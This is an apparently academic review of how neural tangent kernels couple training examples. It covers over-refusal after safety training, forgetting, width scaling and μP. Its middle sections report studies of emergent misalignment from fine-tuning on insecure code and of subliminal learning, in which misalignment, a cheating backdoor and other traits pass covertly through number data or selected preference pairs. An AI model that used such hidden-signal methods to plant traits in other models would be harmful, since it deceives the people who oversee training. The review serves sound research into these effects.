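Training on one input also changes the logits of a second input by the same update, scaled by the similarity of their features. Suppose there are three classes, "4", "9" and "0", with one image of each. Every prediction starts uniform and every feature vector has length 1. The 4 and the 9 have an inner product of 0.8, and the 0 is orthogonal to both. In units of $\eta$, training on the image of the 4 changes that image's logits for "4", "9" and "0" by +0.67, −0.33 and −0.33. Training on the image of the 9 adds −0.27, +0.53 and −0.27, for a total of +0.40, +0.20 and −0.60. The logit for "9"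 therefore rises on the image of the 4, even though the loss on that image pushes it down. If the images didn't share weights, the logits for "9" and "0" would fall equally.

### Answers to other questions

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same effect in language models during supervised fine-tuning, tracking the same kinds of answer as in their DPO runs. The probability of the training answer rose throughout. The probabilities of its paraphrases and the pair's rejected answer rose slightly at first and then fell, although the model never trained on them. Ren and Sutherland's explanation is that learning one answer also raises similar answers through the kernel, but the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. As the model fits its training data, the gradients shrink and the gain through the kernel fades. The probability of randomly shuffled words, which have little in common with the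 training answer, fell from the start.

Given one training question, A, the model became steadily more likely to produce the answer to another, B, though the probability of B's answer rose more slowly than that of the correct one. The probability of preferred answers from the test set, which also belonged to other questions, rose and then fell. The main difference is that the model had trained on B's answer, so the steady rise probably came from the training steps on question B.

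Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases it learned for another. They measured a rise in the wrong answer's log-probability but did not count false statements. The average log-probabilities in their plot lie roughly between −180 and −130, so the model would almost never produce the whole wrong answer, but a hallucination might need only a phrase from it. Ren describes the framework's use on language models as preliminary.

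The kernel's measure of similarity can differ from a reader's. When Ren and Sutherland trained on different kinds of answer and measured the effect on the rest, answers written by ChatGPT strongly reinforced one another regardless of their meaning. They suspect that the model responds to idioms and phrases that ChatGPT often uses.

### Needless refusals

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, attribute this to coupling between prompts, meaning that training on one prompt changes the answers to others. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then resisted over 90% of toxic prompts but also refused more than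 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% during training.

To measure the coupling, they computed the size of the kernel between groups of 25 prompts, using only the first token of each answer. It was large between toxic prompts and harmless ones that sounded toxic, and it stayed fairly steady during fine-tuning. A training step that teaches the model to refuse a toxic prompt should therefore also affect its answers to similar-sounding harmless ones. But the measure is a matrix norm, which has no sign, so only the observed refusals show whether refusing becomes more or less likely.

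Lu and colleagues also tried to weaken the coupling. Before safety training, they trained an intermediate layer to give the two kinds of prompt different activations and froze the layers after it. They report that this reduced needless refusals and preserved the benefits of safety training. The experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the supposed cause. The accompanying theorem shows only that separating the activations lowers an upper bound on the kernel, and the kernel itself could stay the same. The extra training stage used 250 prompts from XSTest, one of the benchmarks for needless refusals, so the results on the other benchmarks are more informative.

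### Forgetting earlier tasks

Coupling can also damage skills that a model already has. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, taught image-and-text models to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles, which the models could not do before. The table shows how this training affected the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to locate objects in pictures from a description.

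| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved | Objects located |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 88.8% |
| Supervised, answers only | 200 | 53% | 6.1% |
| Supervised, with GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 70% | 74.2% |
| Supervised, with reasoning from the reinforcement-trained model | 2,670 | 70% | 84.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27,360 | 66% | 88.4% |

The model kept much more of its old skill when its supervised training used solutions written by the reinforcement-trained copy than it did in the other supervised runs. The choice of data therefore explains much of the difference between the two training methods.

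Zhang and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the size of the kernel between puzzle data and the old task. The bound was much larger for bare answers than for answers with reasoning, consistent with the greater forgetting after training on bare answers. Part of the damage was a change of format. Puzzle answers are lists of numbers, and after training on them, the model often located objects with an unlabelled list instead of the labelled coordinates the task requires.

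However, the size of the kernel gave the wrong order for the two sources of reasoning. GPT-4o's solutions generally had the smaller estimate in the 3-billion-parameter model but caused more forgetting. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues turn to the direction of the effect. If $a_u$ and $a_v$ are the parameter gradients of the log-probabilities of a new example $u$ and an old one $v$, a small step that raises one changes the other by

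$$\Delta \log \pi(v)\big|_{u} \approx \eta\, a_u\cdot a_v \approx \Delta \log \pi(u)\big|_{v}.$$

The original model already assigned fairly high probability to the reinforcement-trained copy's solutions. Zhang and colleagues infer that learning the old knowledge had made these solutions more likely. Since the influence is the same in both directions, training on the solutions should then support the old knowledge.

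The equation is sound, but it describes a symmetry between two steps from the same parameters. The model learned the old knowledge much earlier, so the inference also assumes that the coupling has stayed similar since then. Something else in the original training data could also have made the solutions likely. More convincingly, a direct measurement showed that text representing the old knowledge became more likely as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reinforcement-trained model's solutions, and less likely as it trained on GPT-4o's.

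### Emergent misalignment

In these cases, the affected prompts resemble the training data in wording or format. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a much broader effect, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned language models to write code with security vulnerabilities. The models then gave toxic and other harmful replies to general prompts unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

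Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second control is more informative because the model still learned to write insecure code, so a description of training based only on the code would predict the same effect. The kernel allows a different result because the gradient of an answer depends on the prompt before it.

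The equation for $u$ and $v$ implies that a small training step on insecure code raises the probability of a harmful reply to another question if the gradients for the code and the reply have a positive inner product. This only restates the result unless someone measures those inner products before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closer to a prediction in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They could predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning by using its activations on the test questions before fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions.

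*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets end up with nearly the same misalignment direction in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Removing one such direction at every layer cut a model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

Researchers typically find these directions by subtracting one set of average activations from another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), for example, subtracts the average activations for aligned answers to 50 prompts from those for misaligned answers, and warns that the difference may also capture content or style. The direction describes a model that is already misaligned, so it does not explain why training on insecure code made the model misaligned.

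Blocking the same direction in the weights is much less effective. When researchers removed it from the fine-tuning update, misalignment fell only from 17% to 13%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar contrast: removing a set of directions from the activations eliminated misalignment, but removing it from the weight gradient did not. This may be because each kernel entry is a sum over all trainable parameters, so blocking one route leaves others through which training can raise the same outputs.

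### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that training can change a behaviour that has no visible connection to the training data, which they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, a system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student becomes more likely to say "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the owl prompt. Cloud and colleagues also used code and written reasoning as training data, and transmitted misalignment as well as animal preferences.

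Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%.

The effect usually depends on the teacher and student sharing the same starting model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it for a teacher that has moved a small distance $\Delta\theta_T$ from the shared starting parameters. Let $J$ contain the parameter gradients of the outputs that the student copies. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta\theta_T$. If the student minimizes the squared difference, its first gradient step is

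$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta_T\cdot\Delta\theta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta\theta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever inputs it trains on, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the copied outputs. If the teacher moved by one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, even though the student is not trained on the data used to compute it.

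The two-parameter linear model shows why the inputs need not be related. Suppose training raises the teacher's output for features $(1, 0)$ by adding 0.1 to its first parameter. Its output for features $(0.8, 0.6)$ is then 0.08 higher than the student's. Training the student to match this output, with a learning rate of 1, changes its parameters by $(0.064, 0.048)$, which raises its output for $(1, 0)$ by 0.064.

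The student could instead train on $(-0.8, 0.6)$, which has negative coupling with $(1, 0)$. The teacher's output there is 0.08 lower, and copying it changes the student's parameters by $(0.064, -0.048)$. The output for $(1, 0)$ again rises by 0.064. The coupling multiplies the change once when the teacher learns and again when the student copies, so its sign cancels. Only an input with no coupling, such as $(0, 1)$, would transfer nothing.

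The cancellation requires teacher and student to have the same gradients, so they must start from the same parameters. If their starting parameters differ, training also pushes the student to copy differences unrelated to the trait. The theorem covers only the student's first small step and requires the teacher to stay close to the starting point. When Zhang and Chen moved the teacher further from that point, the student's performance rose at first and then fell.

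The theorem also does not directly apply to the owl experiment, because the teacher's love of owls comes from a system prompt rather than a gradient step, so the teacher and student start with the same parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the prompt acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector. This would bring the experiment closer to the theorem's setting, because adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias parameter. In the paper's tests, preferences that a vector could not produce directly, such as those for raccoons and giraffes, did not transfer to the student.

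### Tests in small networks

Li and colleagues tested the kernel account on a digit classifier with extra outputs that its training ignored. A student trained only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, without seeing any digits or labels, still classified 75.16% of digits correctly. Freezing the layers shared by the two kinds of output reduced its accuracy to 8.37%, but freezing the output layers left it at 73.11%. With a different starting point, accuracy was 9.52%, about what guessing would give. A model that followed only the extra outputs could fit them perfectly without predicting how well the student classifies digits.

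The student's individual steps improved its digit predictions only weakly and erratically, but the improvements added up. Li and colleagues split each step into a part that always helps and parts caused by drifting gradients and other training examples. They assume, without deriving this from the theory, that these other parts are noise that averages to zero.

Random noise also worked better than real digit images. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because noise activates a wider range of features, but they were explaining a result that researchers already knew. The explanation is also not obvious, because one might expect digit images to be more strongly coupled with one another than with noise.

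In a sharper test by Zhang and Chen, a teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and a student copied only the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. One can calculate from the gradients of the digit outputs how much of the teacher's relevant change shows up in those outputs, without looking at the student's results. This share was about zero for two convolutional networks, 0.11 for a small fully connected network and 0.73 for a simulated quantum circuit. The students acquired about 0%, 41% and 95% of the teacher's error rate, respectively. The calculation ranked the architectures correctly but underestimated the transfer in the fully connected network. The convolutional students shared their teachers' starting point but learned almost nothing about the confusion, so a shared starting point is not sufficient for transfer.

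### Replications in language models

Later studies confirm subliminal learning in language models but find that its strength varies with the model and the training data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found it in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma-3-4B, but hardly at all in Ministral-8B. In Qwen, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the student's rate of naming him from 0.06% to 78%. Training on chess moves also transferred preferences, usually more weakly than training on numbers.

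Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often, rather than more often, after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Only about half of its answers about animals were valid after this training, which may have distorted the counts. One-digit numbers transmitted the teacher's preference more strongly than three-digit ones, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to carry less information about it.

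*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, a setting that limits how complex the weight changes can be. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the student's weights. The paper's title is too broad, since Li and colleagues' digit classifier did not use LoRA. The kernel depends on which parameters can change, so it is unsurprising that LoRA and full fine-tuning give different results. But the theorem does not predict that the effect will disappear with full fine-tuning, and nobody has yet explained why it does.

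The system prompt mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. With the same prompt at test time, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers. With Qwen's default prompt, the rate was about 1%, below the original model's 8.9%. In students trained with Qwen's default prompt, switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. When a number prompt and a question about animals begin with the same text, the model processes that text in the same way, so their gradients have something in common. This is a plausible source of the coupling, but nobody predicted from the kernel how much it would matter.

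Other experiments suggest that what spreads depends on the model's existing associations. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and found that transmitting a preference for one item also tended to strengthen preferences for similar items, much as images of a 4 and a 9 affect each other in the digit classifier. The groups of preferences that rose together were broadly similar across five models.

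The hidden signal can carry skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters reached 59.8% after training on unrelated data. The best fixed vector raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 48.8%, so the steering-vector account seems incomplete. In the same study, the signal also carried a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Students trained only on numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of test games.

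Preference data can carry hidden signals between models that don't share a starting model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) measures how much a prompt describing a trait increases a model's log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers in existing preference pairs, then keeps the pairs with the largest increases for their length. DPO on these pairs strengthened the trait even when the student was a different model. Each pair may look ordinary on its own, and a plot of its two log-probabilities would not reveal the trait the set teaches.

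## Networks trained from scratch: coupling that changes during training

The tangent kernel gives the effect of one small training step. The kernel can change as the parameters change, so predicting a whole run requires either a kernel that stays fixed or an equation for how it changes. The best-known example of a fixed kernel is that of an infinitely wide network.

### Why the kernel of a very wide network stays fixed

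Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. They draw each starting weight from a standard normal distribution and divide each neuron's summed input by the square root of the number of its inputs. They let the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another, keeping the depth, the data and the length of training fixed. In this limit, the kernel does not depend on the random starting weights and stays constant throughout training.

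A small network shows why. Let the output be a sum of $n$ products of two weights,

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i v_i ,$$

with target 1 and loss $\tfrac12(f-1)^2$. The kernel is $K = \frac1n\sum_i (u_i^2+v_i^2)$, which starts near 2 when $n$ is large. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{df}{dt} = K(1-f), \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = \frac{4}{n}\,f(1-f).$$

The output changes at a rate that hardly depends on $n$, but the kernel's rate of change contains a factor of $1/n$. If the kernel starts at 2 and the output goes from 0 to 1, the kernel grows by 41% when $n = 1$ and by 0.5% when $n = 100$. Each weight in the wide network moves by roughly $1/\sqrt n$, and these small movements add up to the required change in output. Jacot and colleagues describe the same effect in deep networks, where the change in each hidden neuron's activity shrinks with width but the combined effect does not.

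With a fixed kernel and squared loss, training becomes a linear equation. If $f$ is the vector of outputs on the training data and $y$ the vector of targets, then

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -K(f-y).$$

The error along each eigenvector of $K$ decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, and does not affect the error along the others. For the earlier pair of inputs, with diagonal kernel entries of 1 and coupling 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 for the sum of the two outputs and 0.2 for their difference, so the error in the sum decays nine times as fast. A model that treats the sum and the difference separately is therefore exact for the whole run, even though the two outputs are strongly coupled.

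Jacot and colleagues also find that, in the limit, a network with several outputs behaves like several separate networks with one output each. Two logits for the same input are then not coupled through the parameters, as they are not in the free-logit model, but the same logit stays coupled across different inputs. This result depends on the random initialization, and Razin and colleagues show in their single-token runs that the logits of a trained language model can be coupled.

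Networks of practical width approach the limit gradually. Jacot and colleagues found that after 200 steps the kernel of a network with 500 neurons per layer had visibly grown, while that of a network with 10,000 had hardly changed. They also trained networks on handwritten digits towards a target that differed from the starting outputs along a single eigenvector. The outputs of wider networks followed the predicted straight line more closely. Narrower networks unexpectedly converged faster, probably because their kernels grew.

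### What a moving kernel changes

The case $n = 1$ is the network $f = uv$. If $u = v$ at the start, the two weights stay equal and the kernel is $u^2 + v^2 = 2f$. The exact equation and the version with the kernel frozen at its starting value are

$$\frac{df}{dt} = 2f(1-f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{df}{dt} = 2f_0(1-f).$$

From $f_0 = 0.01$, the exact output reaches one half after $\tfrac12\ln 99 \approx 2.3$ time units. With the kernel frozen at its initial value, it takes $\ln(1.98)/0.02 \approx 34$. The two outputs agree on the first small step and then diverge because the real kernel grows from 0.02 toward 2.

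Speeding up the frozen version by a factor of 15 would make the halfway times agree, but the curves would still differ. The frozen version rises fastest at the start and then slows, while the exact curve stays almost flat at first, accelerates until it reaches one half, and then levels off. A researcher using the frozen equation would take the early plateau as a sign that the network cannot learn the task.

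The frozen-kernel approximation is much more accurate when the output starts closer to the target. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes 0.55 units in the exact equation and 0.69 in the frozen one. The approximation also improves when a starting weight is large. With $u = 10$ and $v = 0.001$, the output is again 0.01, but the kernel is 100 and grows by only 0.02% during training. A large starting weight can therefore keep the kernel nearly constant, as width can. The two starts from 0.01 have the same output and loss, so we can't tell from those values whether freezing the kernel is safe.

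### Deep linear networks

The $uv$ equation also governs much larger networks under special conditions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinearity. A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and targets into modes, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with strength $s$. If the network's current strength for a mode is $q$, and two layers contribute equally to it, then

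$$\tau\frac{dq}{dt} = 2q(s-q),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Every mode has its own closed equation, whatever the other modes are doing.

The equation is exact only if the loss is the squared error, the learning rate is very small, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. The starting weight matrices must also line up with the modes, so that no mode feeds into another. Random starting weights break this last condition and make the modes compete, but in simulations that started from small random weights, the equation was still a good approximation.

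The equation explains why these networks learn the strongest patterns first. From a starting strength of 0.001, a mode with $s = 3$ reaches half its final strength at about $1.3\tau$, and one with $s = 1$ at about $3.5\tau$. A network with a single weight matrix has a fixed kernel, and all its modes reach half strength at the same time, $0.69\tau$ if they start from zero. The timing differs because the kernel in these networks changes during training, so a mode grows faster once it has grown a little.

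Saxe and colleagues compared the prediction with a three-layer tanh network trained on artificial data generated from a branching tree. The modes rose one after another in S-shaped curves close to the predicted ones. They warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem. A tanh network with small weights is nearly linear, so the theory should work early in training and may fail once the weights have grown.

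The models' predictions about depth have less support outside linear networks. The best learning rate should fall in inverse proportion to depth, and the number of training steps needed should level off as layers are added. Both predictions held in linear networks of up to 100 layers trained on handwritten digits, with starting weights that satisfied the alignment condition. Random orthogonal starting matrices also kept the training time independent of depth. For nonlinear networks, the paper's calculations suggest that such matrices could carry error signals through 100 layers without most of them vanishing or exploding. This makes fast training plausible but does not demonstrate it.

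*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) later applied the theory to how children learn categories. In its example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the data than the one between birds and fish, so it forms a stronger mode and the linear network learns it first. An older simulation of a nonlinear network had already shown this order, and the theory explains it with a calculation that readers can check step by step. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks also describe some forms of self-supervised learning well, and training choices that work for them tend to work for their nonlinear counterparts.

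### Alignment between the kernel and the task

Deep linear networks also show how a kernel becomes aligned with the task. In the two-layer case, the kernel's value for the link between input pattern $\alpha$ and output pattern $\beta$ is $q_\alpha + q_\beta$, the sum of the current strengths of the two modes. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and one mode to learn, if all the strengths start equal and tiny, the kernel is initially the same in every direction. Once the network has learned the mode, the kernel is largest along that mode, half as large for links that share one of its two patterns, and almost zero elsewhere.

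The usual measure of alignment is the cosine between the kernel and the matrix $yy^\top$ built from the targets. In this example, it rises from 0.10 to 0.43. Growth in a kernel's overall size, which Jacot and colleagues saw in narrow networks, acts like a higher learning rate. A change in alignment also alters which outputs move together, an effect that no single learning rate can reproduce.

### Fixed kernels on real architectures

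Whether this matters in practice depends on how well a fixed kernel can do. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) showed how to calculate the infinite-width kernel of convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. They compared these kernels with finite networks of 1,024 channels per layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. Pooling here means averaging over all image positions before the final layer.

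| Layers | Plain network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

Arora and colleagues put the gap between networks and their kernels at 5 to 6 points, which fits most of the deeper networks with pooling. The shallowest networks scored lower than their kernels, and the plain three-layer network never fit its training data. Depth helped the plain networks far more than their kernels. To make the comparison fair, the researchers left out data augmentation and several other standard techniques, so the networks scored below the best of the time.

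With very little data, fixed kernels did better than trained networks. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared the two on samples of 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images. At 320 images, a 14-layer kernel scored 36.6% and a trained ResNet-34 scored 33.2%. At 1,280 images, ResNet-34 could score higher. A plausible reason is that a few hundred images are too few for the network to learn better features than the ones it starts with.

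In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) compared ordinary-width versions of LeNet and AlexNet, two early image classifiers, with linearized copies whose kernels stay fixed at their starting values. They also widened every layer, by a factor of 60 in LeNet and 4 in AlexNet. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Network and data | Ordinary, normal width | Linearized, normal width | Ordinary, widened | Linearized, widened |
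|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.2 | 93.2 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet, ten kinds of snake | 53.8 | 35.2 | 57.0 | 39.2 |

As the theory predicts, the gap narrowed with width, but on photographs it stayed large even in the widest networks that fit in memory. At normal width, the outputs of LeNet and its linearized copy diverged almost immediately. Part of the gap arose because the linearized LeNet failed to fit its training data, classifying only 42.9% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly.

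A frozen kernel can predict a network's final outputs well without describing how training produced them. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) recorded every parameter change in 15 small networks as they learned a sine curve, then tried to reconstruct the outputs from the ten most important directions of change. The reconstruction explained 99.8% of the variance at epoch 20,000 when each direction's effect on the outputs was recalculated during training, but it grew steadily worse when those effects were frozen at their initial values. A linearized network trained separately still predicted the final curve well, because it could reach the same target by its own route.

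The method compresses a training run into ten directions, far fewer than the number of parameters, but it finds them only after the run is over, so it cannot forecast the run. The number of directions needed also depends on the task. In small language models that all fitted their training data perfectly, the effective number of directions averaged 3.8 for copying a token and 13.0 for memorizing random labels.

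### Missing features or the wrong optimizer

The gap is usually explained by feature learning. A fixed kernel can only reweight the features the network starts with, whereas training a real network changes those features to suit the data. Samarin and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because their gaps were larger on harder datasets, where good features should matter more.

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that kernels lag behind modern networks at least partly because of the optimizer. In this account, an infinitely wide layer already contains every feature that training could produce, so training can select the useful ones by changing the final layer's weights. But the standard kernel construction imitates plain gradient descent, while modern networks train with Adam, which uses momentum and adjusts the step for each parameter.

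To test this, Sernau replaced some blocks of a six-layer language model with alternatives and trained each model for 40,000 steps. The standard kernel did worse than an ordinary block whose first weight matrix was frozen. Neither could learn features in that block, so feature learning can't explain the difference. A new kernel that imitates a variant of Adam closely matched the frozen block.

This is good evidence that the optimizer matters, but the new kernel matched the frozen block, not the fully trained one. Sernau expects them to converge at infinite width and leaves the test to later work. The theorem is also about what an infinite layer can represent. A finite layer might need an enormous number of random features to contain the right ones, and gradient descent might take a very long time to select them.

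The optimizer cannot explain the earlier results on images. Arora and colleagues trained their networks with plain stochastic gradient descent and solved for the kernels' predictions exactly, and the deeper networks still outperformed the kernels. Samarin and colleagues used the same optimizer, with momentum, for both the ordinary and the linearized networks. A better explanation for these results is that kernels and linearized networks do not learn features. In language models, the optimizer and the lack of feature learning probably both contribute, but Sernau's brief experiments do not show how much each contributes.

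### Learning rates that transfer across widths

Infinite width does not have to mean a fixed kernel. For the network with $n$ products, dividing the sum by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ and multiplying the learning rate by $n$ gives

$$\frac{df}{dt} = K(1-f), \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = 4f(1-f).$$

Without the factor of $1/n$, the kernel now grows from 2 to 2.83 as the output goes from 0 to 1, at any large width. Each weight moves by an amount that does not shrink as the network widens, so features still change in the infinite-width limit.

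The maximal update parametrization, or μP, extends this scaling to practical networks. It sets each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that every layer's updates change the network's internal activity by about the same amount at any width. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues turned it into a method for choosing learning rates. Developers tune a small model, then copy its settings to a large one of the same design without further tuning.

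Under the usual scaling, a learning rate tuned on a narrow network does not carry over to a much wider one. In the network with products, standard starting values give a kernel of about $n$, so a learning rate that suits one width is far too high for a network ten times as wide. In *Tensor Programs V*, the best rate for an image classifier shifted by about a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192, but with μP it stayed the same. Settings tuned on a model with 13 million parameters gave better results than the published ones for BERT-large (350 million parameters), and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model gave better results than the published ones for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the tuning took 7% of the compute of the full training run.

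This is a success for width theory, and developers of many openly documented language models have since used versions of μP. But the theory only gives a learning rate that stays good as width grows. It doesn't predict how any particular output will change during training.

Learning rate transfer was used in practice before it was proved. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, showed that for deep linear networks under μP, the best learning rate approaches a nonzero constant as width grows. Under other scalings, including the one that fixes the kernel, it shifts substantially with width.

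*ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) proves that residual networks converge to a limit with feature learning as depth and width grow together. In these networks, each block adds its output to a running vector. For a well-chosen shape with $P$ parameters, the error in the internal activity is at most of order $P^{-1/6}$, so halving this bound takes 64 times as many parameters. The result covers a fixed number of training steps, and its constants grow faster than exponentially with that number. The paper's experiments ran for 15 steps on ten data points. The theorem establishes that the limit exists, but it is far from describing the long training runs used for language models.

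### Why transfer works, and where it stops

Researchers now doubt that μP works for the reasons first given. The derivation takes width to infinity while holding the number of training steps fixed, but real runs take far more steps than a layer has neurons. The derivation also assumes that weight updates align closely with the activations they act on.

In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), Kosson, Welborn and colleagues checked the second assumption while training language models. The relative change in a layer's output equals the relative change in its weights multiplied by an alignment ratio. μP assumes that this ratio grows with the square root of the width, so it makes weight updates smaller in wide networks. The ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width tested, so making the updates smaller became a mistake.

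Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, can correct that mistake. With the AdamW optimizer, the relative size of the updates settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Raising $\lambda$ by the same factor by which μP lowers $\eta$ therefore eventually gives wide and narrow networks equal relative updates. Learning rates transferred well with this adjustment, but poorly in longer runs with ordinary weight decay. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly acts as a gentler start to training, and they could largely replace it with a longer or stronger warm-up of the learning rate.

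Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) gave a different explanation in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They listed four differences between μP and a standard scheme and trained language models with all 16 combinations. Nearly all of the benefit came from the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. The standard scheme lowers this layer's learning rate as the network widens, which makes training unstable. Correcting that one rate made the standard scheme about as good as μP.

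The two explanations are compatible. Kalra and Barkeshli compare two schemes that both divide the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, so their experiment cannot show whether that division is useful. Kosson and colleagues examined that division and found it useful only early in training.

A third result is harder to reconcile with the others. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found no significant gain from giving the embeddings or other parts of the model their own learning rates. They also compared μP with a formula fitted to smaller runs, in which doubling the training data lowers the best learning rate by 22% and doubling the model's size lowers it by 14%. For models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, the formula's learning rates gave clearly better scores than μP's on two knowledge tests.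 These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both methods also had to extrapolate to a longer run, so μP's weaker result may not come from its treatment of width.

Other recent tests support learning-rate transfer across width itself. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) tested models that combine attention with state-space layers. Under standard scaling, copying the small model's learning rate raised the large model's loss by 1.1% to 8.7% compared with retuning. Under μP, the large model with a copied learning rate reached slightly lower loss than the one retuned under standard scaling.

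Depth needs its own correction. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that μP transferred well between widths but not to a much deeper model. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as models grew from 8 to 24 layers, with width increasing in proportion. A depth correction kept the best rate between 0.014 and 0.016 but did not improve the best loss at any size. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) also confirmed transfer across width but found that longer runs need a lower peak rate, so a rate tuned in a short run will be too high for a long one.

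## Fine-tuned language models: how far the coupling stays fixed

A network trained from scratch has to learn its features, so its kernel can change a lot. A pretrained language model already has useful features, and fine-tuning may need to change them only slightly. Likewise, in the network $f = uv$ with equal weights, the frozen-kernel equation was more accurate when the output started closer to its target. If earlier training has brought the output to 0.9, the kernel grows only from 1.8 to 2.

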